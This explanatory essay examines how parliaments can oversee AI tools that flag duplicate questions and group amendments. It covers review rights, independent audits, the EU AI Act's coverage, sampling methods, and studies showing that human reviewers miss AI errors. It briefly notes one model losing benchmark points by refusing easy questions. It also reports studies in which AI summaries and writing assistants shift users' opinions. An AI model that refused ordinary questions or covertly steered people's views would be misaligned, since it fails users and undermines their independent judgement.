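A member whose question or amendment has suffered from a tool's mistake mainly wants someone to look at it again, and the rules could give her a right to this. In the Commons, the member who asked about bus routes in Luton could have a second clerk compare her question with the one about Derby, without seeing the similarity score or the first clerk's opinion. The second clerk would still need both questions, so a review "without the tool" can only mean one that ignores the tool's assessment.

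EU data protection law contains a similar idea, but it generally applies only to decisions about a person that rely solely on automated processing. A decision can fall outside that protection if a clerk takes part in it. A parliamentary right would have to cover decisions that a tool only influenced, and the administration would have to tell members when this had happened. The cards the Table Office sends could say that software had found the earlier question.

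The extra work seems manageable for questions. At a 6% rate, the Table Office would have issued 48 cards on its busiest day. If members had asked for a second opinion on a quarter of them, clerks would have had to reconsider 12 questions.

Amendments are a greater risk, because a member who wants to delay a bill could table a thousand and demand a review of each. The chamber could set a deadline, limit the number of requests and let a party choose which of its amendments to use them on. A member should also have to identify the decision she objects to, such as how staff grouped her amendment. The second official could then review only that group while the software's order for all other amendments stayed in place.

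## The view that someone independent must audit the tools

People who favour independent audit want someone outside the office that chose the tool to measure its errors and publish the result. A second clerk who reconsiders a question can correct one decision, but she works for that office, and she can learn almost nothing from one question about how often the tool goes wrong.

Supporters of independent audits argue that even honest clerks can be pleased with a tool that performs badly, because they never see the duplicates it misses. The supplier has a more obvious reason to judge the tool kindly, since it wants its contract renewed.

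Outside auditors have found problems in software that government bodies were already using. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it examined did not meet its basic requirements. The nine were not a random sample and none belonged to parliament, so little can be inferred from the figure about amendment software. But the audit suggests that regular use is weak evidence that anyone has tested a tool properly.

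### What existing auditors may examine

Internal auditors work inside an organisation and check how its managers control risks and spending. EU financial rules require every EU institution, including the European Parliament, to have an internal auditor. In the US House of Representatives, the Speaker and the leaders of both parties jointly appoint an inspector general, who reports to both sides. An internal auditor could ask whether anyone tested a tool before the chamber bought it, and whether anyone has tested it since. But internal auditors mostly examine administration, and they depend on the institution they audit.

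National audit offices are more independent, but their access to parliaments varies. The National Audit Office's *Restoration and Renewal of the Palace of Westminster* (2026) describes the British office's work as auditing public bodies' accounts and examining whether they spend money well. It is less clear whether the office can examine how well the House of Commons spends money without being asked. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, MPs heard in the mid-2010s that the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the office, had no such right and needed a formal request from the House. But an earlier answer in Hansard (1991) said he could decide for himself whether to study the House of Commons Commission's spending. Parliament rewrote much of the law on public accounts in 2000, which may explain the difference. The later answer is probably the better guide.

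If the House did ask, a value-for-money study could come quite close to measuring the duplicate tool's accuracy, because a tool that misses half the duplicates is not effective. But the law bars the office from questioning the merits of policy objectives. The office could report how many wrong flags the 80% threshold produces and leave members to decide whether that is too many.

The US Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and either house or a committee can have it evaluate a government programme. In 2015 it criticised how the Library of Congress, part of the legislative branch, managed its technology. It is less certain that its powers cover software the House uses for its own debates, though a request from the House would remove most objections. Under Article 287 of the EU's founding treaty, the European Court of Auditors examines whether the EU institutions spend money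 lawfully and manage it soundly. It can do this without a request and on the institutions' premises.

Data protection authorities oversee how organisations handle personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) does this for the EU institutions, and in 2019 it reprimanded the European Parliament over its use of a US company, NationBuilder, for an election campaign website. EU data protection law can also apply to national parliaments. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee of inquiry, and that Austria's ordinary data protection authority could supervise the committee. Such an authority could find that a chamber keeps members' unpublished drafts in a log for too long, but it would have much less reason to check whether an AI tool had made a mistake such as confusing Derby with Luton.

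Ombudsmen investigate complaints about poor administration. The European Ombudsman can examine the European Parliament's administration but considers Parliament's political work outside its mandate. The British Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate only the bodies on a statutory list, and the House of Commons is not on it.

Suppose a tool puts a member's amendment in the wrong group and she doesn't get a separate vote on it. The audit office could ask whether the software was worth its price, the data protection authority whether it handled her name and draft lawfully, and the ombudsman, in some systems, whether staff dealt properly with her complaint. None of them is expressly tasked with finding out how often the tool groups amendments wrongly and how this affects debates and votes. No parliament is known to have given that task to anyone else.

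### Why the EU AI Act leaves these tools out

The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap. It requires documentation, logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this list is exhaustive.

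One of its eight areas is called "administration of justice and democratic processes", but it covers only software that helps courts and similar bodies to research or apply the law, and software intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A vote among members on an amendment is neither an election nor a referendum. The Commission also gives an example of software that falls outside the list, a tool that uses a parliament's website to track which amendments elected officials submit.

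Its court examples show that a tool's classification depends heavily on the institution using it. Court software that only sorts incoming cases by type can be exempt from the high-risk class because its task is narrow or preparatory. If the software also recommends whether a case is admissible, the exemption no longer applies, even if court staff review the recommendation. A tool that recommends whether an amendment is admissible does a very similar job for a presiding officer, but it isn't on the high-risk list. Transcription software is outside the high-risk class even in a court.

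Some of a parliament's other software can be high-risk under Annex III, which covers recruitment. A program that shortlists applicants for a clerk's job would therefore carry more legal duties than one that helps a clerk reject an amendment.

The guidelines were still a draft in September, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a court would have to read the list very broadly to include the sorting of amendments.

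The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, including other annexes, but left Annex III unchanged. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postpone the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use by the 2027 date, unless they significantly change the design.

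The Commission can propose adding uses to Annex III, but the European Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months. The Parliament could therefore veto a change that would cover its own amendment software.

Supervisors do have a reserve power to act against any AI system that presents a risk, even if it is not high-risk, under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 156 System of market surveillance and conformity of products*. For the EU institutions, the supervisor is again the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whose *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, inspect premises without notice, restrict a system and impose penalties. These go well beyond what most committees could do to a parliament's software. But the risk has to concern health, safety or fundamental rights, and a badly grouped amendment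 would seldom qualify.

The EDPS also has much else to supervise. In a voluntary survey in 2025, it found more than 100 AI systems in use or under development across the roughly 80 EU institutions. It is still setting up its procedures for AI audits, and it says staffing and funding are a difficulty. Auditing 100 systems at a rate of one a month would take more than eight years.

### How an audit would work

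Audit offices have started to publish methods that a parliament could borrow. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, published in the journal of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, recounts that Dutch interest in the subject grew after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law. The Dutch audit office later wrote a white paper for public auditors with those of Norway, Finland, Germany and the UK. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, auditors usually examine these algorithms in a special audit of performance or legal compliance, and may also have to check the computer systems around the model.

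The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* draws on pilot audits and includes a catalogue that auditors can work through. The method is still fairly new. Britain's National Audit Office admitted in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many machine-learning models in public decision-making. A 2025 paper, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, proposes a framework that covers generative AI and follows a system through its whole life cycle.

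An auditor of the Commons duplicate tool could start with the documents, which should show what the tool is for, which model it uses, who chose the 80% threshold and why, and who may change it. If nobody can give a reason for the threshold, that is a useful finding. The auditor would next check which data the tool searches, because a tool that searches only the current session will miss repeats of older questions, however good its model is. For a tool trained on past decisions, such as the Italian Senate's classifier, the auditor would also look at who made those decisions and how consistent they were.

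The auditor then tests the tool on cases where the right answer is known, and counts false matches and missed duplicates separately. Amendments are harder to test because experienced clerks can group them differently. The auditor could ask two clerks to group the same amendments without seeing each other's work or the tool's. If the tool disagrees with each clerk about as often as the clerks disagree with each other, it is performing roughly like a clerk.

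An audit should also compare how often the tool wrongly flags each party's questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the tool wrongly flagged 19 of the 950 that were new. Suppose opposition members wrote 600 of those 950. If the tool is equally likely to wrongly flag any party's new questions, the opposition should receive about 12 of the 19 wrong flags. Chance alone would give it 15 or more about 11% of the time, so a count of 15 would be only weak evidence of bias. But if there were ten times as many questions and the opposition received 150 of 190 wrong flags, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

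The reason might still be wording rather than politics. A party whose staff reuse templates will submit many similarly worded questions, and a tool that never sees a member's name could flag them more often. The auditor can check this by rewording the questions without changing their meaning and running them through the tool again.

All of this measures the tool on its own. The auditor also needs the log to find out what happened in real decisions. Without it, the auditor can test today's tool but cannot reconstruct why the office refused a question in March.

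### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower if the rate were higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other samples with no errors, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of decisions checked, so a sample of 100 puts the rate below about 3%.

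This works less well for errors that are rare but important. In the example, five missed duplicates are hidden among 936 unflagged questions. The 57% chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them comes from multiplying five chances. The chance that the first duplicate is outside the sample is 836/936, for the second it is then 835/935, and so on:

(836 × 835 × 834 × 833 × 832) / (936 × 935 × 934 × 933 × 932) ≈ 0.57

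With a sample of 300, the chance of finding none would still be 14%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 420 questions, nearly half the total.

A clean result can also sound better than it is. If the auditor checked 300 of these 936 questions and found no missed duplicates, it could be 95% confident that the tool had missed no more than seven in total. Seven errors would be fewer than 1% of the unflagged questions. But if the tool had found 45 duplicates, those seven would be 13% of all duplicates, which is the figure that matters to departments.

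Creating duplicates usually takes less time than searching for them. Clerks could reword 100 old questions and submit them to a test copy of the tool. If the tool found 90, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it finds between about 82% and 95% of duplicates of this kind. At five minutes each, the rewording would take just over eight hours, whereas checking 420 real questions at ten minutes each would take 70 hours. Clerks may not reword questions the way members do, so the auditor should check some real questions too.

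The auditor also has to choose the sample, because an office could easily pick cases it remembers as going well. The sample should include busy days, since good results in a quiet week are weak evidence of how the tool and the clerks will do when 800 questions arrive in a day.

### The objection from parliamentary autonomy

Letting outsiders test a parliament's software also gives them some involvement in its procedure. If an auditor reports that a tool grouped amendments badly, the report implies that the presiding officer accepted a bad grouping, and the party that lost the vote will quote it. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights applies to any "place out of Parliament" as well as to courts, and that could arguably include an auditor's office. Where the government controls the audit office or its budget, ministers could use audits to pressure the chamber that is supposed to hold them to account.

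This objection is much stronger against auditing rulings than against auditing software. An auditor can run last year's amendments through a tool and publish its error rate without saying how anybody should have ruled or voted. The results also can't disrupt debate on a bill if they are published after the chamber has finished with it. Parliaments already accept outside auditors for their accounts, although those accounts rarely affect which amendments reach a vote.

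A chamber's autonomy also allows it to invite an auditor. In a House of Commons review of its services, the director general for operations explains that she chose Lord Morse to lead it because he had headed the National Audit Office and knew Parliament from the inside, as a member of the House of Lords with no party. The arrangement respected the House's independence, but the official responsible for the services chose the reviewer. An administration that fears a bad result could choose not to invite an auditor. A chamber could avoid this by requiring regular audits in its rules and letting the auditor choose the cases and publish the findings.

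The auditor could also belong to the legislature but not to the office that runs the tools. The Comptroller and Auditor General is already an officer of the House of Commons and independent of the government. Austria similarly set up a separate data protection authority for its parliament after the Court of Justice's ruling. The chamber would still decide the auditor's budget and powers, so a majority could weaken an auditor it disliked. Joint appointment by both sides, as with the US House's inspector general, makes this harder.

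A panel from other parliaments would have less stake in the result. Its clerks would have experience of sorting amendments at night, and national audit offices already review one another's work this way. But a Finnish clerk can't easily judge whether two Italian amendments mean the same thing, and reviewers may be gentle with colleagues who will review them next year. A mixed panel would probably work better, with outside statisticians choosing the sample and retired clerks from the parliament being audited judging the cases.

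For the House of Commons, a standing request to the National Audit Office looks like the simplest choice. It would need no new body, and the office could hire retired clerks to make the procedural judgements. A parliament that doesn't trust its national audit office would be better off with its own auditor or the panel.

### Suppliers' secrets and changing models

Even an auditor with the chamber's full support may get little information from the supplier. In Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Buildings (Restoration and Renewal) Bill (Second sitting)* (2019), a member explains that the National Audit Office could look at a contract between the government and a company but had no right to see the company's accounts. An auditor seeking a model's code or training data could face the same difficulty.

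An auditor can measure errors despite this secrecy, just by submitting texts and recording the results. The secrecy matters more when the auditor wants to know why the tool makes mistakes, or whether the supplier trained it on the test questions. Old parliamentary questions are public, so the supplier may well have trained the tool on them. The chamber should therefore include new questions in the test and keep them confidential.

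The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI products, has stronger powers over suppliers. Under the amended Act, if one company developed both the model and the product built on it, the Office can order that company to provide access and explanations, and can appoint outside auditors. But the European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a parliament's auditor could not count on receiving it.

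An audit can also go out of date. If it takes three months and the supplier updates the model every month, the published error rate will describe a version no longer in use. A chamber can prevent this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where the model changes only when staff replace it. A contract can also require the supplier to keep the same version for a period, but suppliers eventually retire old models.

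When an update is unavoidable, staff can run the same test before and after it. If the new version gives different results for 12 of 500 test questions, staff need to read only those 12 to judge whether the update is an improvement. They should replace some of the questions every year, because a supplier that knows the test can adjust its product to pass it.

Even if the tool is not updated, a threshold that worked on older questions may produce more false matches if members start drafting with chatbots and their questions become more similar in style. An audit should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps a year, or sooner if the model or the threshold changes. The log has to record the model version and threshold beside every result, because otherwise a member who disputes a decision cannot tell whether any audit covered the tool that influenced it.

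## Whether human review catches a tool's errors

Between audits, a parliament depends on the person who reviews a tool's output before it takes effect, and everyone in the debate over oversight relies on that person to some extent. The administration can answer for a tool because a clerk makes the final decision, and rules that reserve a decision to a named official depend on that official doing more than signing. If clerks usually accept what the tool shows them, these safeguards are weaker than they look.

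Even a tireless clerk can catch only some of the tool's errors. If it wrongly flags two questions as duplicates, she can correct the mistake by reading them carefully, but nothing on her screen shows her the duplicates it missed.

### How much people should check

The IPU's guidance on human oversight describes three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision the system makes. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during development and then monitor the system once it is running. A "human in command" also considers the system's wider legal, social and economic effects. The IPU asks parliaments to assess the risks of each AI system thoroughly, check AI-generated content more frequently, and give a specific position or body the authority to withdraw a tool that fails to meet standards. But it acknowledges that approving every decision is not always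 feasible or even desirable, especially when there are many, so it bases the type of oversight on each tool's risk and leaves parliaments to decide which outputs a person must read.

At a conference of US state legislatures in Chicago in July 2026, Mark Egge, who calls himself an "AI evangelist", argued that blanket requirements for human review were becoming outdated and that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. Rey takes this to mean that as AI systems build up a good record, fewer decisions will count as high-stakes each year, until mandatory review stops working as a rule. Egge had not answered Rey's request to explain his position when Rey published this reading, so the steady decline may not be part of Egge's proposal.

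It is sensible to check the order of votes more closely than subject labels. But if staff stop checking the labels because the tool has a good record, nobody will notice when the labels get worse, and the record will seem perfect. Egge's approach would work only if staff kept checking a random sample of the low-stakes output indefinitely.

The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that works with legislatures, instead proposes an "Institutional AI" framework under which only people may vote, sign documents and authenticate the official record, however good the software becomes. AI can take on more of the other work, such as drafting, depending on the stakes. The tools would also use the parliament's own records to answer questions such as where a bill stands. Rey, writing in the foundation's newsletter, favours this framework.

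The permanent line leaves out most of the decisions that AI tools influence, though it is easy to defend because voters elected people to vote. If software puts two amendments in the wrong order and nobody notices, the chamber may adopt a different law even though members cast every vote themselves and an official signs the result. To prevent this, Institutional AI would have to treat grouping and ordering as high-stakes work. Chile's colour-coded declaration is stricter about documents, since fully automated documents lose their official value, but it also doesn't establish how carefully anyone has read the others.

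Rey considers Mauritius close to a working example of Institutional AI, although its National Assembly developed its system independently. The Assembly describes the system in the IPU's *Towards the intelligent parliament* (2026). It set up roles, responsibilities and risk management before introducing the technology, then built a generative AI portal with help from the United Nations Development Programme. The portal searches the Assembly's structured data before it answers. It summarises debates, analyses legislation and public consultations, and helps draft parliamentary questions. People check its output before publication. A separate system transcribes debates almost in real time, and the reporters keep full authority over the official record.

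This order is sensible, though the formal AI policy was still in development in July 2026. The account doesn't include how many errors reviewers catch or miss. Because the checks come before publication, they protect the public more than they protect a member who reads an unpublished summary the night before a debate.

### Experiments with people who check AI's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice mistakes when nothing warns them. The researchers asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, and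 gave them unlimited time to read the code, test it with their own examples or question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor therefore couldn't have found the bad work by asking people how sure they were.

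Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that participants would have fixed the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

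A clerk who checks amendments does similar work, because she has to compare finished-looking output with requirements that the software may have misunderstood. She has probably done this for years, so the advanced programmers are the better comparison, and many of her decisions are simpler than finding a fault in a program. But she has less time, since a clerk with 3,000 amendments to check before a night sitting could not spend 5.8 minutes on each.

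A visible mistake made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the second group had only six people. If the pattern holds for clerks, one bad match will make a clerk read the next one closely, and a run of good matches will undo the effect. A more accurate tool could then make clerks less careful, because they would see fewer mistakes.

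Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and participants' confidence hardly changed. Still, feedback on real mistakes is easy to give and seems a more promising way to help clerks than reminding them to be careful.

Explanations have done less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked an AI agent's work. People given the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A chamber might want its duplicate tool to explain each match, for instance "both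 questions ask about closed bus routes in a city". This would save a clerk time, but that explanation is also true of the questions about Derby and Luton, and it could make a false match look more justified.

### Whether professionals defer to the tool

Being answerable for their decisions may not make clerks harder to mislead. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The choice of system therefore did more for fairness than the presence of a human overseer.

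Lending has little in common with sorting amendments, but the participants were lending professionals, and the same type of error can occur in both kinds of work. Each piece of biased advice can look reasonable on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many cases. A clerk who reads one party's flagged questions on Monday and another's on Tuesday has no good way to notice that the tool flags the first party's questions too often.

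Judges are perhaps the closest parallel to a presiding officer, since they make formal decisions under their own names. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a trial of a tool for assessing defendants in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. It also covers several studies in which people often overrode AI advice. Neither result shows whether the human review was good, because overriding a tool helps when its recommendation is wrong but does harm when it is right.

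Some overrides make decisions worse. In one of the sentencing studies in the review, the defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges overrode the algorithm's advice. A clerk may similarly be more willing to overrule the tool for a member she knows well. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, so the quality of review depends a good deal on who does it.

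One possible remedy is to have the clerk decide on her own answer before she sees the tool's. An older experiment, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, shows that this gives only partial protection. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They did so in 33% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. The system was biased, so many of these changes were probably for the worse. But judging faces at a glance is very different from reading amendments, and a clerk who has written down her reasons may be less likely to change her answer.

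None of these experiments took place in a parliament. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on human oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory and no longer reflects how people oversee AI at work. The experiments are good evidence that people can miss errors placed in front of them while feeling confident, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many errors the Table Office or the Italian Senate misses.

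### Why near-identical amendments are a special problem

Reviewers usually save time by checking a few cases and trusting the rest, but this is less reliable with current AI models than it seems. If a tool has put three almost identical amendments in the right group, a clerk will reasonably assume that the fourth is also in the right group, but the tool may have misplaced it.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI models answer easy questions. They wrote 136 questions that most people could answer, and three close variants of each, with changes such as different names or a different order of clauses. They put all 544 to 18 models several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter test gave a model credit for a question only if it answered the question and its three variants correctly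 on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that test.

Some fall is inevitable. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). The pattern of the errors matters more here. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four variants, and failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail another. In one family that Kelly and colleagues describe, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made few mistakes on the other three.

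Suppose members table 1,000 amendments to the renting bill in 250 sets of four, and each set makes the same change for four kinds of tenant. A language model classifies each amendment as on or off the subject of the bill and is right 97% of the time, so it makes 30 errors. If the errors fall independently, about 11% of the sets, or 29 of the 250, will contain at least one. In nearly all of these, the model will have given one member's amendment a different answer from three others that should have had the same one. A clerk who checks one amendment from an affected set will usually pick a correct one and miss the error.

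The test did not use parliamentary tasks, so results in a parliament could be better or worse. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers, but amendments are text. On the question families without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. However, some of the wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail. Models could make the same mistake with amendments, which often change one detail of a familiar clause.

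Inconsistent answers to the same question are mainly a problem with generative AI. A program that compares texts by a fixed formula, as many similarity tools do, gives the same texts the same score every time, although it can still treat close variants differently. A chamber that wants consistency can use such a program where it works well enough. It can also run a generative model several times on each amendment and send a clerk every amendment on which the answers differ. This would miss the cases where the model is wrong every time, which account for about half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured.

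The strict measure would also help a chamber choose a supplier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% and 91% on a single try, but 92% and 63% on the strict measure. About four points of that 29-point gap came from questions that Claude refused to answer.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. Without tools, individual participants correctly answered 91% of the original questions in the final set. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models did best, and best on pictures, where the models did worst. This is a good reason to combine the two, but it also suggests that a tired clerk may not be more accurate than the tool on long, repetitive texts.

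### Errors that no reviewer is shown

Staff can find the duplicates a tool misses only by checking the cases it did not flag, which takes time the tool was supposed to save.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates human review outside parliament, in payment checks under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target, even with the AI flagging every error it could in principle detect. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reached it, even with the AI flagging just 60% of those errors.

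The simulation depends on assumed error rates, and no real staff took part. A benefits office can also put a price on its mistakes more easily than a parliament can. But parliamentary clerks face the same choice between relying on the flags and searching some of the unflagged questions by hand.

Omissions from summaries are harder to notice because the reader does not know anything is missing. Suppose an amendment gives tenants four months' notice but exempts student housing, and the line on the voting list says "Extends notice to four months." The line is true, so a member who checks it for errors will find none, and she may vote for the amendment without knowing it excludes the students in her constituency. Somebody has to read the amendment itself to find the omission.

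Staff who approve a summary before publication, as in Mauritius, can therefore find a missing argument if they compare the summary with the full debate. If they read only the summary, they can correct the grammar, and perhaps a wrong name, but will probably approve a fluent text that leaves out the opposition's main point.

### When the tool influences the reviewer's own opinion

Review also assumes that the reviewer's judgement is independent of the tool. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a person in the middle of a group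 of 100 up or down ten places. Summaries at the top of the page had a somewhat stronger effect than those in the middle.

Members usually have party positions and will resist a summary that contradicts them. They are more like the study's participants when they reach the four-hundredth amendment of the evening, barely know its subject and have a one-line explanation to read. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, but they found no such pattern in attitudes for summaries stressing harms.

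Drafting help can have a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about political issues while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with suggestions the researchers had biased. In a survey afterwards, the participants' own views had moved towards the assistant's. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and few people realise that such tools are influencing them.

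A parliament would not deliberately buy a biased AI assistant, so this experiment shows what could happen more than what usually does. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any AI assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer, even if its makers try to keep it neutral. If hundreds of parliamentary assistants draft with the same approved model, its choices will reach many offices at once.

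A related study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, examined whether AI changes how a writer's opinions appear to others. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their views. The writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers of those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme.

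In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings made no reliable difference. Some writers had to acknowledge a notice about such effects before they edited the text and again before they chose a version, but they edited about as often as the others and liked the AI text just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. A trained system that selected among several drafts did reduce it, but people liked the results less.

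These writers resemble a member's assistant more than a clerk. An assistant knows the member's politics and may lose her job over a bad text, so she would probably edit more than 23% of the time. Across 20 of the measures, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model was given only how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. A member who writes her own draft before using the chatbot seems to keep more control over how her position is presented.

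The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that the British Cabinet Office also concluded that warnings and human oversight can miss some risks. The Cabinet Office created a toolkit to find those risks and applied it to a case in which 6,000 government staff used tools such as ChatGPT. The toolkit helped identify problems including biased messaging. Civil servants drafting official text work in conditions much like those of parliamentary staff, but the Cabinet Office was looking for kinds of risk and did not count how many errors people caught.

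### What a parliament could measure

No parliament appears to have published the share of a tool's errors that its staff catch. The most direct way to measure that share is to plant errors and count how many staff catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A supervisor in the Table Office could add false matches, such as the pair about Derby and Luton, to the lists that clerks see. Before a card went to a member, she would remove any false match that a clerk had accepted.

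Suppose she planted 100 errors on quiet days and 100 on busy days, and clerks rejected 90 of those planted on quiet days and 70 of those planted on busy days. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. The office would then know that review works fairly well in normal conditions and that it needs more staff, or fewer questions, on days when 800 arrive. Planted errors might also keep clerks alert, if the result of the experiment with programmers applies to them.

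For amendments, the test should use bills the chamber has finished with, so that it cannot disturb a live vote. Half the clerks would group a set of amendments with the tool's proposed grouping in front of them, and half without it. Experienced colleagues who did not know which half had used the tool would then judge the results. If the clerks with the tool repeated its mistakes and the others did not make them, the review would be weaker than the chamber had assumed. The test should include close variants of the same amendment, and part of it should run under a realistic deadline.

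To decide between reviewing everything and reviewing according to the stakes, a parliament also needs to know how often review makes a result worse. If 30 of 1,000 subject labels are wrong, and staff correct 12 but change five correct labels to wrong ones, the net gain is seven correct labels. At one minute per label, the review takes nearly 17 hours, or about 2.4 hours for each additional correct label. Egge would have a strong case for dropping the full review of these labels and keeping a sample. For the order of votes, the same figures would support checking every amendment, because a single error could change the law.

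Summaries need a different test. An official would read 50 amendments in full and write down what each one does before seeing its summary. If she listed 200 effects and the summaries left out 20, the tool would have missed one effect in ten. The chamber could then ask other staff to approve the same summaries under their usual conditions, and count how many of the 20 they put back.

Staff may dislike these tests, especially if their managers could use the results against them. A chamber could publish office-wide totals and keep individual scores private, as long as each clerk saw her own mistakes.

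## Whether oversight protects the minority as well as the majority

The parties can disagree about what a tool should do even when it is accurate and the clerks are careful. A government wants its bill passed on time. The opposition rarely has the votes to change the bill, so many of its amendments are meant to advertise other policies or make ministers defend their own, and some are meant only to cause delay. Faster processing of amendments therefore mostly helps the government, while software that writes them helps anyone who wants delay.

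### The 82 million amendments of 2015

In September 2015, the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would end its equal status with the Chamber of Deputies. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, tabled 82,730,460 amendments. He submitted 200 on paper and the rest on DVDs, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano.

A computer program had generated the amendments. *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments* (Notarstefano, 2016) describes software of this kind, originally written to fill websites with slightly different copies of the same text. The user marks places in a sentence and lists alternative words for each, and the program produces the combinations. With two choices at each of 27 places, it can produce 134 million versions. Araco and colleagues call the episode a "war of algorithms" because the Senate's staff also needed software to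 put the amendments in order.

The League withdrew about 11 million of the amendments before the debate. On 29 September the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled that the Senate would not receive most of the rest. The official record, the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), gives his reasons. He relied on his power to judge whether amendments are in order, which he had to be able to use within the Senate's timetable. He could not argue that senators had no usable text, because staff had numbered and ordered all the amendments. He put the original total at 85 million and estimated that examining them all would take 17 years, which works out to about six seconds per amendment, day and night.

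The ruling spared amendments that the League had already tabled in committee. Blitz Quotidiano put the number left at 383,500, which would still have taken 266 days to vote on at one a minute without a break.

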